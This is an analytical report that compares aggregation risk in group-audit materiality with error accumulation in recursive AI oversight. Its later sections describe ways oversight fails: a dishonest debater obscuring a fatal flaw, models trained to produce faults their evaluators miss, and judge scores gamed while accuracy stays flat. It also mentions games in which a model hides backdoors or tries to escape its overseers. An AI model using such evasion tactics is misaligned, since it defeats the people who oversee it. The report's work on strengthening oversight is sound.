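| Firm | Group materiality, as a share of pre-tax profit | Performance materiality, as a share of materiality | Component materiality |
|---|---|---|---|
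| A | 5–10% | Up to 70% | 50–95% of group materiality |
| B | 3–5% | 40–75% | 60–90% of group materiality |
| C | 5–8% | 50% or 75% | Calculated from size and risk |
| D | 3–5% | 50–75% | Professional judgement |
| E | 5–10% | 50–80% | Calculated from size and risk |
| F | Up to 5% | 50% or 75% | Calculated from size and risk |
| G | 3–10% | 50–75% | No specified range |
| H | 5–10% | 40–75% | Professional judgement |

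(The FRC's web version of the review is an AI conversion of the original PDF, and the FRC warns that nobody has verified it. Its table and text do agree on the component guidance.)

Firms D, G and H gave their auditors no numbers for components. A and B gave indicative ranges that depended on a component's relative size. The other three multiplied a measure of the component's size by a factor for its risk.

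The lower ends of the ranges at A and B, like a fixed percentage, don't fall as the number of components grows. If every component gets at least 50% of group materiality, the thresholds of six components add up to at least 3.0 times group materiality, above the 2008 table's limit of 2.5 times. With a minimum of 60%, the total already exceeds the table's limit at four components.

The upper ends allow much more. If the auditors of the running example's five subsidiaries each tested directly to a threshold of £950,000, they would check about 316 items in total, compared with 600 at £500,000. If each subsidiary had a £250,000 overstatement made up of fictitious items, the chance that at least £1 million in total went undetected would be about 13% with the higher threshold and 1% with the lower. In practice, the auditors would first reduce component materiality to a working figure, so both risks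 would be smaller.

The choice of group materiality adds to these differences. For a group with pre-tax profit of £100 million, an auditor at firm B could set group materiality at £3 million and a component's threshold at 60% of that, or £1.8 million. An auditor at firm A could set them at £10 million and £9.5 million. Both would be following their firm's guidance, but firm B's auditor would test about five times as many items at the same component.

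The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2013) examined 26 audits at the six largest firms and found that auditors mostly set materiality at the highest level their firm permitted, whatever risks they had identified. At four of the six firms, all or most of the audits also used the highest permitted performance materiality. The 2017 review found three firms where auditors had chosen the upper end of a range without enough justification. The tops of these ranges therefore matter more than they would if auditors rarely used them.

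### Breaches of the ceiling, and thresholds nobody added up

One of the 32 audits in the 2017 review had a component threshold equal to group materiality, which the standard then in force prohibited. The same firm's internal checks had found another component with a threshold above group materiality. Through their own monitoring, seven of the eight firms had found problems with materiality, including component figures that auditors had miscalculated or misapplied. The firms looked for the causes audit by audit, and the FRC encouraged them to look for firm-wide causes too.

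The 2013 review found more breaches. In one audit, a component's materiality was higher than the group's. In three others, the auditors capped component materiality at the lower of group materiality and the subsidiary's own statutory materiality, so a component could be given the full group materiality.

That makes four problem audits out of 26 in 2013 and one out of 32 in 2017, but these numbers are too small to establish that audits improved. If the true rate had been the same in both periods, and both samples random, at least four of the five problem audits would have fallen in the 2013 review about 12% of the time. The samples were also not random, and the 2017 review added two smaller firms.

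The other failures in 2013 are arguably more relevant to aggregation risk. In several audits, the group auditors took too little part in setting the component figures. In one, they had left all the figures to another team in the firm's international network, and the file held no evidence that they knew what the figures were. A group auditor who does not know the figures cannot add them up or judge whether the total is reasonable. In two audits, the auditors recorded no rationale for component materiality. In another, they called the component's working figure "prudent" although it was the highest their firm allowed.

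Few people outside the audit team were likely to notice how auditors set component materiality. For its 2017 review, the FRC spoke to 36 chairs of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's auditors. Only 17% of them, about six, had discussed component materiality with the auditors. One of these chairs had asked for a lower figure at a component that worried the committee. Investors at an FRC meeting in September 2017 were surprised to learn that every firm's guidance allowed component thresholds to add up to more than group materiality.

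### Inspection findings in 2025 and 2026

In ICAEW's May 2026 webinar slides, the presenters criticise auditors for setting component thresholds mechanically, with "aggregation risk ignored". They compiled this criticism from two years of findings by the FRC, ICAEW and two other British professional bodies, ICAS and ACCA. They give no counts, so it is unclear how common the problem was.

The inspectors' own summaries put more emphasis on supervision. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), which covers 116 inspections, lists group audit oversight among the six areas that inspectors examined most often, but not among the six with the most significant findings. The one key finding on group audits in an FRC summary from October 2025 was that the group auditor had too little evidence about a financially significant component, partly because of limited involvement in the component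 auditor's work. In a presentation on its own inspections, ICAEW (2026) lists weak planning, direction, supervision and review, problems in auditing the consolidation, and difficulties when a small firm has to direct a larger component auditor.

These summaries don't support the idea that badly set component thresholds are among the main reasons group audits fail inspection. They don't contradict the webinar either, because an inspector could record an unexplained threshold as a planning or documentation failure, and a list of the most significant findings leaves out lesser ones.

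Inspection findings do not give a failure rate for all group audits, because inspectors usually choose audits that look risky or important. The FRC warned in 2025 against extrapolating from its sample to all of a firm's audits, and IFIAR, the international forum of audit regulators, gives a similar warning with its annual survey. The FRC partly addressed this problem in 2025–26 by adding a sample of lower-risk audits at the six largest firms. It found no significant difference in quality between those and the high-risk ones, but this result covers overall quality and the FRC does not break it down by component thresholds.

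### Figures in published audit reports

British auditors publish their materiality figures, so researchers have a much larger sample than inspections provide. The FRC's *Snapshot 2*, by academics at three British universities, covers 396 audit reports issued in 2021 for FTSE 350 companies and large companies on AIM, London's market for smaller companies. Auditors most often set performance materiality at 75% of materiality, but one audit firm used 50% in more than a third of its sampled reports.

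Under the current standard, that choice limits every component's threshold. With group materiality of £1 million, each threshold must be below £750,000 at one firm and below £500,000 at the other. If each firm set all five subsidiaries' thresholds at 80% of its limit, the thresholds would be £600,000 and £400,000, and the samples would total 500 and 750 items.

Of the 396 reports, 326 described group audit procedures. Among these, 92% gave the number of components in scope and 91% gave the share of the group that the work covered. The study did not collect component thresholds, so it cannot show how much error auditors allowed across a group.

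Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan, in *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports*, examined how auditors set group materiality. They hand-coded the 2015 audit reports of 328 FTSE 350 companies and found that auditors used many different benchmarks and percentages, and often adjusted the company's reported profit before applying the percentage. Practices were similar in a later sample from 2020.

One of their examples shows how large the effect can be. Rolls-Royce reported a pre-tax profit of £160 million for 2015. Its auditor added back £1.3 billion of items and set group materiality at 4.5% of the result, or £66 million. The same percentage of reported profit would have been £7.2 million. The adjustment may have been reasonable, since profit that swings widely from year to year is a poor guide to what matters to investors. A component with half of group materiality would have a threshold of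 £33 million with the adjustment and £3.6 million without it. By comparison, moving from the bottom to the top of firm A's component range less than doubles the threshold. Anyone who studies only component percentages will miss much of the variation in how closely auditors look.

Some audit reports disclose component materiality, usually as a range. The auditor of NCC Group (2022), a British cybersecurity company, set group materiality at £1.4 million and used figures from £360,000 (26% of group materiality) to £900,000 (64%) at nine components. A year earlier, group materiality was £1.2 million and the range was £220,000 (18%) to £550,000 (46%). Between the two years, the highest component figure rose by 64% while group materiality rose by 17%. This could reflect lower assessed risk or a change in the size of a component, but readers cannot tell which from the range alone.

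The range also leaves the aggregate multiple uncertain. The thresholds would add up to 2.7 times group materiality if one component had £900,000 and the other eight had £360,000, and to 5.4 times if eight had £900,000 and one had £360,000. The 2008 table allows a multiple of 3.0 for nine components, and NCC Group's auditor would have stayed within that only if the seven undisclosed thresholds averaged £420,000 or less. An auditor could remove this uncertainty by also publishing the sum of the thresholds.

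Later accounts from NCC Group show a parent company's own threshold that was too high for the group audit. In 2024, performance materiality was £2.4 million for the group and £2.5 million for the parent company's separate accounts. An auditor who used the parent's figure for the group audit would have broken the current standard. The same problem appears in 2025, when the group figure was £2.25 million and the parent's was higher.

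In other reports, auditors confirm only that they followed the basic rule. The auditor of Brooks Macdonald, a British wealth manager, states that each component in scope received a materiality figure below the group's. In a group with many components, figures that meet this rule could still add up to 10 or 20 times group materiality.

### An experiment with partners and managers

Audit reports disclose the thresholds that auditors chose, but companies differ so much that it is hard to tell which choices were good. An experiment can give every auditor the same company. In *Can combining judgment decomposition and notetaking improve group auditors' sensitivity to qualitative risk?*, Backof, Christensen and colleagues (2025) did this with 88 audit partners and managers. Steven Glover, one of the researchers, also worked on the 2008 table.

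*The benefits of a 'decomposed' approach to group audit planning* (Journal of Accountancy, 2019) describes the experiment's design. The participants came from four national and eight regional American firms and had 14.5 years of experience on average. Each planned the audit of a fictional group with seven components. Two components were risky because of their size. Others had qualitative risks, meaning reasons for concern that don't depend on size, and audit experts had confirmed that these risks were significant.

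Participants decided which components were significant, how much work to do at those components, and what materiality to use there. Some made each decision in the usual way, looking at all the evidence together. The others considered the size-related and qualitative risks of each component separately and wrote down a judgement on each before making the planning decisions.

Both sets of auditors planned about the same total work, but those who worked step by step directed more of it to the components with qualitative risks. They responded to the two large components as well as the other auditors did. Glover suggests that the other auditors may have spread work over smaller, less risky components to reach a target percentage of the group's total.

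This is good evidence that experienced auditors underweight unquantified risks and that a simple change in procedure helps. Auditors who are sure they already consider such risks have some reason to doubt it. But the intervention combined separate judgements with notetaking, so comparing it with the usual approach cannot show how much each part contributed.

The experiment is weaker evidence about thresholds. Neither the paper's abstract nor the interview gives a separate result for component materiality, and the improvement could have come mostly from the other two decisions. The current international standard no longer includes the first decision, whether a component is significant. The researchers defined quality as attention to the risks they had written into the case. Nobody carried out the planned audits, so the experiment cannot show whether the better plans would have caught more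 errors.

Better judgements about single components also do not limit the total error that the thresholds allow. To test whether participants limited that total, researchers would have to compare the sum of each participant's thresholds with a standard such as the 2008 table, or check whether participants lowered their thresholds when the same business had more components.

### Errors that nobody found

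No study of real audits measures aggregation risk directly, because the risk depends on errors that the auditors missed. Inspectors read the auditors' working papers and do not audit the subsidiaries again. They can see that a subsidiary's threshold equals group materiality, but not whether the group's accounts were wrong as a result. The accounts may be free of errors despite reckless thresholds, or contain a missed fraud despite careful ones.

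The errors that auditors found give some evidence about the errors they missed. If component auditors regularly found overstatements in several subsidiaries at once, the group auditor would have reason to assume that the missed errors were highly correlated too. Investors at the FRC's 2017 meeting wanted auditors to publish more about the types of error found at components, whether or not they were corrected. Such data would help researchers estimate the correlation on which the square-root rule depends, but it would leave out any error that every auditor was likely to miss, such as one caused by a misread policy.

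Researchers often use restatements as a substitute for direct evidence of missed errors. A restatement, a company's correction of its published accounts, usually means that an error got past the auditors. Dwyer and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Choudhary and colleagues, who used inspection data on 2,150 American clients of the eight largest US audit firms. Higher materiality was associated with fewer audit hours, lower fees and smaller proposed corrections. In extreme cases, it was also associated with more restatements.

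That pattern matches the sampling formula's prediction and is some evidence that thresholds affect what auditors find. It does not prove that high thresholds caused the restatements, because a firm under pressure to cut its fee might both raise its thresholds and do careless work. The study also concerns materiality for the whole company, so it does not directly show how to divide that figure among subsidiaries.

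*FRC Quality Inspections and Materiality Judgment*, a study of listed British companies from 2017 to 2022, reports contrary evidence. Auditors lowered materiality after an FRC inspection, as did colleagues in the same office whose audits the FRC had not inspected, but audit quality did not improve. The researchers suspect "symbolic compliance". The two studies may be compatible, because a small reduction in materiality may do little when only extreme thresholds lead to restatements, and auditors who lower the published figure may not change their tests to match. In either case, a lower threshold does not by itself show that an audit was better.

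Restatements also reveal only the errors that someone later discovers. If 1% of groups restate their accounts, the share with a material error could be 2%, with half of those cases discovered, or 10%, with one in ten discovered.

For aggregation risk, the bias can run in either direction. Suppose any undetected error has a 30% chance of coming to light after the audit. A single error of £1.25 million then has a 30% chance of leading to a restatement. If the same amount consists of five unrelated errors of £250,000, at least four must come to light before the known total reaches £1 million, and the chance of that is only 3%. Nearly all the cases that component thresholds are meant to prevent would then go without a restatement. But if the five errors share a cause, and finding one leads the company to check every subsidiary, the chance rises to 83%. A count of restatements would therefore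 overrepresent errors with an obvious common cause relative to unrelated errors that add up to a material amount.

Even if every misstatement were discovered, researchers would need about 1,100 groups with strict component thresholds and 1,100 with loose ones to distinguish reliably between a restatement rate of 2% under the strict thresholds and 4% under the loose ones. The FTSE 350 has only 350 companies. Researchers would also need to know the threshold at every component, which they cannot get from audit reports that give only a range.

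## How much error each evaluator may make in recursive AI oversight

AI developers have a problem similar to the group auditor's when a model's output is too long or too technical for one person to judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modeling to deal with this problem.

In ordinary reward modeling, a person gives feedback on an AI model's work. A second model, the reward model, learns from this feedback to predict what the person would approve of, and developers use its scores to train the first model. The method fails if the person can't tell good work from bad. In the recursive version, developers first train assistants this way on simple tasks. The assistants then help the person evaluate a harder task, so developers can train a more capable model, which can help evaluate an even harder one.

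Suppose developers want a model that writes novels. A person would take far too long to read and grade every draft. Assistants could instead summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose, and a person can judge this work well enough to train the assistants. With each level, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation.

Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which managers evaluate the people who report to them, up to the chief executive. They call it an important open question "whether errors accumulate" from one level to the next. Mistakes by the assistants might lead to larger mistakes in the next model, or training might dampen them, for example if some models learn to look for other models' mistakes.

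### Matching the audit terms

| Group audit | Recursive oversight |
|---|---|
| Group materiality | The error that developers can tolerate in the final verdict |
| Component auditor | Sub-evaluator, which judges one part of the task |
| Component threshold | The error that developers can tolerate from each sub-evaluator |
| Clearly trivial threshold | The level of doubt below which a sub-evaluator reports nothing |
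| Aggregation risk | The chance that undetected errors in the parts together make the final verdict wrong |
| Group-level controls | Checks on the whole output, such as running a finished program |
| Component outside the scope of the audit | An aspect of the task that no sub-evaluator examines |

The last row matters more for AI than for audits. A subsidiary that nobody audits may well have accurate accounts, but Leike and colleagues warn that if the evaluation leaves out one aspect of a task, the new model may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction.

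Other writers have compared AI oversight with financial auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likens developers' system cards for their models to financial statements. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) points out that group auditors already struggle to supervise component auditors on familiar work, and predicts more trouble when they subcontract the audit of an algorithm. The closest parallel is *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026), which grades how independent an AI auditor is. No published work appears to compare component thresholds with the error allowed to each AI evaluator. That comparison is this report's own, as are any calculations below without a citation.

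### A tree with 64 verdicts

Suppose a judge splits a task into four parts, each part into four, and each of those into four again. At the lowest level, 64 sub-evaluators each give a verdict, and the verdicts pass up through 16 intermediate judges, then four, to the top judge.

If any wrong verdict spoils the result and each sub-evaluator is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of failure is

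1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 96%

The same formula gave 23% for five subsidiaries. To keep the top-level risk to 2%, each sub-evaluator could be wrong only 0.03% of the time, or about once in 3,200 verdicts.

The intermediate judges can also make mistakes when they combine correct verdicts. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) divides the total permitted error equally among all the steps in the tree. This tree has 85 steps, 64 at the bottom and 21 above, so each may fail about 0.024% of the time. Equal division leads to over-auditing in a group audit, but here it is almost exact. For the 64 bottom steps alone, dividing 2% equally gives 0.031% each, and the precise figure for independent errors is 0.032%.

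Some evaluation systems do work in this all-or-nothing way. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes one that breaks an AI agent's work into a tree of steps. By default, a step fails if anything below it fails. With 64 checks that each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, such a system would fail 96% of flawless runs.

Any check can raise a false alarm, but only the check responsible for a faulty part can miss its fault. If a run has one fault, the chance of a miss is therefore 5%, however many other checks there are. A higher-level judge can also re-examine every reported failure and dismiss the false alarms, but nothing similar prompts it to look for missed faults. The chance of missing a fault somewhere in the tree depends on how likely each part is to have a fault that its evaluator misses. If one part in five has a fault and evaluators miss 5% of faults,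 that likelihood is 1% per part, and the chance of at least one missed fault in the tree is 47%.

Errors can also vary in size. Suppose each of 64 sub-evaluators awards points for its part, the judges above add them up, and developers can tolerate an error of eight points in the total. If the errors are independent and average zero, then under the square-root rule each sub-evaluator may be off by one point, with the tolerance halving at each level from eight points to four, two and one. If all the errors run in the same direction, each sub-evaluator may be off by only an eighth of a point. If the correlation between errors is just 0.1, the tolerance is about 0.37 points.

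Shared errors are therefore harmful when scores add up, but they can reduce the risk in the all-or-nothing tree. If all 64 sub-evaluators made their errors on the same 5% of tasks, the final verdict would fail 5% of the time instead of 96%. Developers need to know how the verdicts combine before they can say how much error each verdict may contain.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

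The errors discussed so far are accidental, but in AI debate, another method for judging hard questions, one side may introduce errors on purpose. Two models defend opposing answers and break their arguments into smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly. Researchers hoped that an honest debater could always lead the judge to the flaw in a false argument.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of this idea with human debaters and judges. In these tests, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

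Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes designed to be hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, and therefore has none at all. The honest debater knows from a standard test that the number has factors, so one of the two claims must be false. But to say which, the honest debater would have to learn something about the factors. The dishonest debater can then split each claim into smaller ranges, and the honest debater still can't say which claim is false.

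Barnes and Christiano think a judge could see through this example, because testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They had more trouble with physics questions. A dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. The debater argues that the claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument contains several plausible false claims, and an honest opponent can't tell which claims are false.

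Suppose one of the 64 lowest claims in the tree is false and nobody knows which. Each sub-evaluator could reasonably report 98% confidence, and a judge reading the reports one by one would see nothing wrong. Someone checking claims at random would have to examine 61 of the 64 for a 95% chance of finding the false one. The five clean audit reports on accounts that were £1.25 million wrong had the same weakness, but the individual errors there were small, whereas here a single false claim invalidates the conclusion even though the doubt about each claim is small.

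An honest argument can look just as doubtful. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single low-level claim to favour the honest side. They thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. They concluded that judges could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite several flaws. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

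### The reply in prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover model answers the question and splits its argument into sub-claims. An estimator model gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose estimate it disputes and marks the estimate as too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge. The prover gets a larger reward when the estimate is further from the truth, but only if it marked the right direction.

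In the argument with one false claim among 64, the estimator can give each claim a 1-in-64 chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks will probably be true, and the estimate will then be off by less than two percentage points, so the prover earns almost nothing. The estimator has still rejected the argument, because its 64 probabilities add up to one expected false claim.

The drawback is that an estimator can reject a correct argument in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest prover can win only if its argument is stable. To define this, start with the correct answers to the sub-claims. Replace them with answers that may be wrong, in any pattern, as long as each one is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable at that step if, for every value of ε, the combined answer is then wrong with probability at most

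ρ × ε

When ρ is small, small errors in the sub-claims have little effect on the conclusion. The first version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects both the definition and the theorem.

The next table applies the condition to the 64-verdict tree when every sub-claim is in fact true.

| Rule at each level | ρ | Failure at the top with 5% errors, if independent | Failure with 5% errors, in the worst pattern | Tolerance at the bottom for a 2% risk in any pattern |
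|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sub-claims must be true | 4 | 96% | 100% | 0.03% |
| Any three of the four are enough | 2 | Below 0.001% | 40% | 0.25% |

Under the more forgiving rule, a wrong answer at the top requires at least eight wrong verdicts in particular places. Independent errors almost never produce that pattern, but errors with a shared cause might. The stability condition covers both cases because it allows any pattern of errors. It resembles dividing group materiality among the components, except that each level divides the permitted error by ρ instead of by the number of parts.

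Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, used the same quantity to work out how much checking is necessary. In their version, the second debater picks a sub-claim at random, with a higher chance for those that matter more to the conclusion, and repeats this down to the bottom of the tree. If the conclusion is false, one run through d levels exposes a false claim with probability of at least 1 ÷ ρ^d. For a 95% chance of catching it, the debaters need about

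3 × ρ^d runs

This is the audit sampling formula, with ρ^d in place of balance ÷ threshold. It gives about 192 runs if all four sub-claims must be true at each level, and 24 if any three are enough. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions.

The number of sub-claims does not always matter. If a claim holds when most of 99 published papers support it, and two thirds of them do, then ρ is about 4. Three such levels would contain nearly a million claims at the bottom, but about 192 runs would still be enough. If only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one bad paper can overturn it, ρ rises to 50, and the second debater has to check them all.

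Prover-estimator debate addresses the obfuscated-arguments problem by rejecting unstable arguments, including correct ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. Its usefulness depends on how many important questions have stable arguments that the prover can find and whose sub-claims it can answer. Arguments for scientific conclusions based on many studies may be stable, but a mathematical proof usually is not, because one wrong step can ruin it. For mathematical steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest proofs that a computer can check. They also name systematic errors in human judgment as an unsolved problem, which better rules for choosing claims would not remove.

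### Where the audit parallel fails

A £250,000 overstatement adds the same amount to the group's error whichever subsidiary it is in, but the effect of an evaluator's wrong verdict depends on the other verdicts and on the rule for combining them. In a review of a computer program, 63 minor checks may matter less than one check on whether the program deletes customers' data. Auditors can use the 2008 table of multiples to calculate a tolerance from the number of components, but developers can't calculate one from the number of evaluators alone. They would have to estimate how far each verdict could change the outcome.

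Copies of one model also probably share more mistakes than component auditors do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. Aksu's formula shows the effect. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of correct verdicts and 20% of wrong ones. Each independent acceptance then quadruples the odds that the verdict is right. A verdict with a 5% chance of being wrong starts at odds of 19 to 1, and after four independent checkers accept it, it has a 0.02% chance of being wrong. The 64-verdict tree would then fail 1.3% of the time. If the four checkers are copies that always agree, the last three add no information, and the tree would fail 57% of the time.

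Ghanem and Al-Bander express this as a floor on the risk. Suppose every copy of a model misses 5% of faults, and 4% are faults that all the copies miss. A hundred copies would still miss 4%. Pairing one copy with an evaluator based on a different model, which misses 10% of faults independently, would cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, although the second evaluator is less accurate by itself. They caution that two evaluators with no components in common may still fail on the same hard cases, so developers need to test the assumption of independence.

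Another difference is that a finance director needs knowledge and intent to keep false sales below the auditors' thresholds, while training can lead a model to produce faults that its evaluator misses without either. If the evaluator rewards answers with a certain kind of fault, training makes that fault more common. Suppose the evaluator misses one fault in 20 before training. If training removes every fault it can see and leaves the others, its miss rate rises from 5% to 100% because only the faults it misses remain, even though the evaluator itself hasn't changed.

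*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a mislabelled test case that penalised an AI agent for correctly pointing out missing tax clauses. An automatic process was rewriting the agent's instructions to raise its score, and it removed the rules on tax compliance, which raised the score but made the agent worse. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a study in which a judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% during training while the accuracy it was supposed to measure stayed at 20%.

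The kind of error matters more here than the rate. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger make progress stall or collapse. An evaluator that makes random errors 5% of the time may therefore be safer to train against than one that makes exploitable errors 1% of the time.

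A larger audit sample lowers the risk of missing an error by a known amount, provided the auditors recognise errors when they see them. More computation does not dependably lower that risk. Suppose a model answers 20% of hard questions correctly, and its evaluator accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the evaluator accepts an answer, that answer is right 71% of the time. Allowing 1,000 attempts instead of ten makes it more likely that the evaluator accepts something, but an accepted answer is still right only 71% of the time. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) adds that when developers train on the errors an evaluator catches, the training data never includes the wrong answers it accepts as mistakes to correct.

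Auditors can end a chain of checks with evidence from outside it, such as a bank's confirmation of a balance. An AI evaluator often has only another evaluator to confirm its work. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that adding levels cannot solve this problem, because nothing certifies that each new evaluator is adequate. In recursive reward modeling, a person gives feedback at every level, but this helps only where the person can recognise a mistake. Running a program or an experiment gives stronger evidence because the result doesn't depend on an evaluator's opinion.

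### Audit practices that carry over

The most useful practice to copy is that component auditors report misstatements below the component threshold, so that the group auditor can add them up. Sub-evaluators could likewise report a probability of error with each verdict instead of a simple pass. Suppose 64 sub-evaluators each estimate a 2% chance that their part is wrong, but report only chances above 5%. The top judge receives 64 clean reports. If the estimates are accurate and the errors are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one part is wrong.

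If the all-or-nothing tree allows a 2% risk at the top, the clearly trivial level would be well below 0.03%, since 64 unreported doubts of that size would use up the whole allowance. Few evaluators could estimate such small probabilities reliably. Developers could still set the reporting level low and have each sub-evaluator give the reason for its doubt. The top judge could then distinguish 64 separate doubts from a single doubt about a shared assumption, which might mean a 2% risk in total.

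When group auditors find an error in one subsidiary, they also look for it in others. If a judge finds that one sub-evaluator has misread the instructions, other copies of the same model have probably misread them too. The judge should reopen the verdicts that depended on that reading, including those reported with high confidence.

Checking the whole output can replace some of the work of checking its parts, as group-level controls do in an audit. Checking the whole is also the only protection against faults in how the parts interact, such as two sections of a program that each work alone but not together.

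Auditors revise their thresholds when they find more errors than expected, and developers need to revise theirs more often. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the share of wrong answers one verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rate on one AI agent does not in general apply to another, and recommends auditing a random sample in which every case has a known chance of selection. The sample has to include verdicts nobody has questioned.

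Sampling can confirm that sub-evaluators meet a tolerance only if the tolerance is not too strict. By the rule of three, a person would have to recheck about 9,500 verdicts, or every verdict in about 150 trees, and find no errors to be 95% confident that sub-evaluators are wrong no more than 0.03% of the time. For the 0.25% allowed when any three of four sub-claims are enough, the person would need to recheck only 1,200 verdicts.

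## Measured error when AI evaluators are combined

Researchers can often measure how the errors of AI evaluators combine. They can set tasks with known answers, or plant faults in good work, and count what the evaluators miss, which auditors can rarely do.

### Book summaries built from parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of a recursive scheme at OpenAI, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for it to read at once. For a typical book, the model summarised about 200 short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on through four levels to a single summary of the whole. People gave feedback on individual summaries. Judging the summary of one part took minutes, while reading a whole book took more than 12 hours.

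For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had not seen. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model's summaries sometimes scored 5 or 6, but on average they scored well below those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than the summaries at any single step. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors accumulating at each level. Leike and colleagues had left open that possibility in their proposal for recursive reward modeling.

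Small losses at each level compound into a large loss at the top. If each of the four steps kept 90% of the important points it received, the final summary would contain only 66% of those in the book. For the final summary to contain 90%, each step would have to keep 97.4%.

Some errors began at the lowest level because the model was given too little of the story. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model reported a request for a character's hand in a dance as a proposal of marriage. Other errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which many small details suggest growing love or resentment, but each is too minor for a chapter summary, so the book summary can miss a major theme. A group audit carries the same risk when many errors go unreported because they fall below the clearly trivial threshold, and those errors share a cause.

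Raters compared each summary only with the text the model had received for that step. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries, so a summary could score well while faithfully repeating an error from below. A tolerance for each step therefore does not limit the error in the final summary unless someone sometimes checks against the original text. Wu and colleagues suggest letting raters consult the book. They also found that raters agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent, so poor summaries at lower levels also made ratings at higher levels less reliable.

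The lower score for whole books does not show exactly how much error accumulated, because summarising a novel in a few paragraphs may be harder than summarising a passage, and only the final raters had read the book.

### How many levels of oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a different kind of stack, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. The paper measures single levels of oversight with four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. In Backdoor Code, for example, one model hides a malicious change in a program and the overseer has to spot it.

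They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every loss. They then calculated the chance that oversight succeeds at every level by multiplying the chances for each level. For a target model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, the best number of levels gave these results:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds at every level |
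|---|---|
| Debate, in which a judge chooses between two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players look for a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames, in which an AI tries to escape from a company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

Adding a level makes each step easier but creates another chance to fail. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable model 91% of the time, and developers want to oversee a model 800 points stronger. If skill at overseeing and skill at evading both rise point for point with general ability, the formula gives:

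| Levels | Chance that each level succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Four levels are best here, and 20 are no better than one, but the best number depends on the task. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so more levels helped as the gap widened. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more. Two levels were best for some gaps there, but one was best for large gaps.

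If developers accept a 2% risk of failure over four levels, each level may fail only 0.5% of the time. An overseer would need a lead of about 920 points in the game itself to achieve that, but its lead in the example is 200.

Engels and colleagues tested only single levels, so the figures for nested oversight come from the model and assume that levels succeed or fail independently. If the four levels in the example tended to fail together, all of them could succeed up to 76% of the time instead of 33%. A flaw that survives one level could also make the next level's work harder. The opponents were instructed to deceive, and the AI models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The trade-off between the number of levels and the difficulty of each one does not depend on those percentages.

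### Judges that make the same mistakes

Developers can also put several judges at one level and take a majority vote. Suppose three judges are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong in

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

of cases. If they always err together, the majority is wrong 5% of the time and the two extra judges add nothing.

Measured correlations fall between these cases. In the nine-judge panel that Kohli tested, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The mistakes also tended to run in the same direction. About half of the mistakes on the 51 items were false reports of a contradiction.

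The next table applies this correlation to three judges, assuming they vote identically on 39% of tasks and independently on the rest. The last column is for the tree of 64 verdicts in which any wrong verdict makes the result wrong.

| Errors of the three judges | Majority wrong | Tree fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.7% | 37% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 2.4% | 79% |
| Always together | 5% | 96% |

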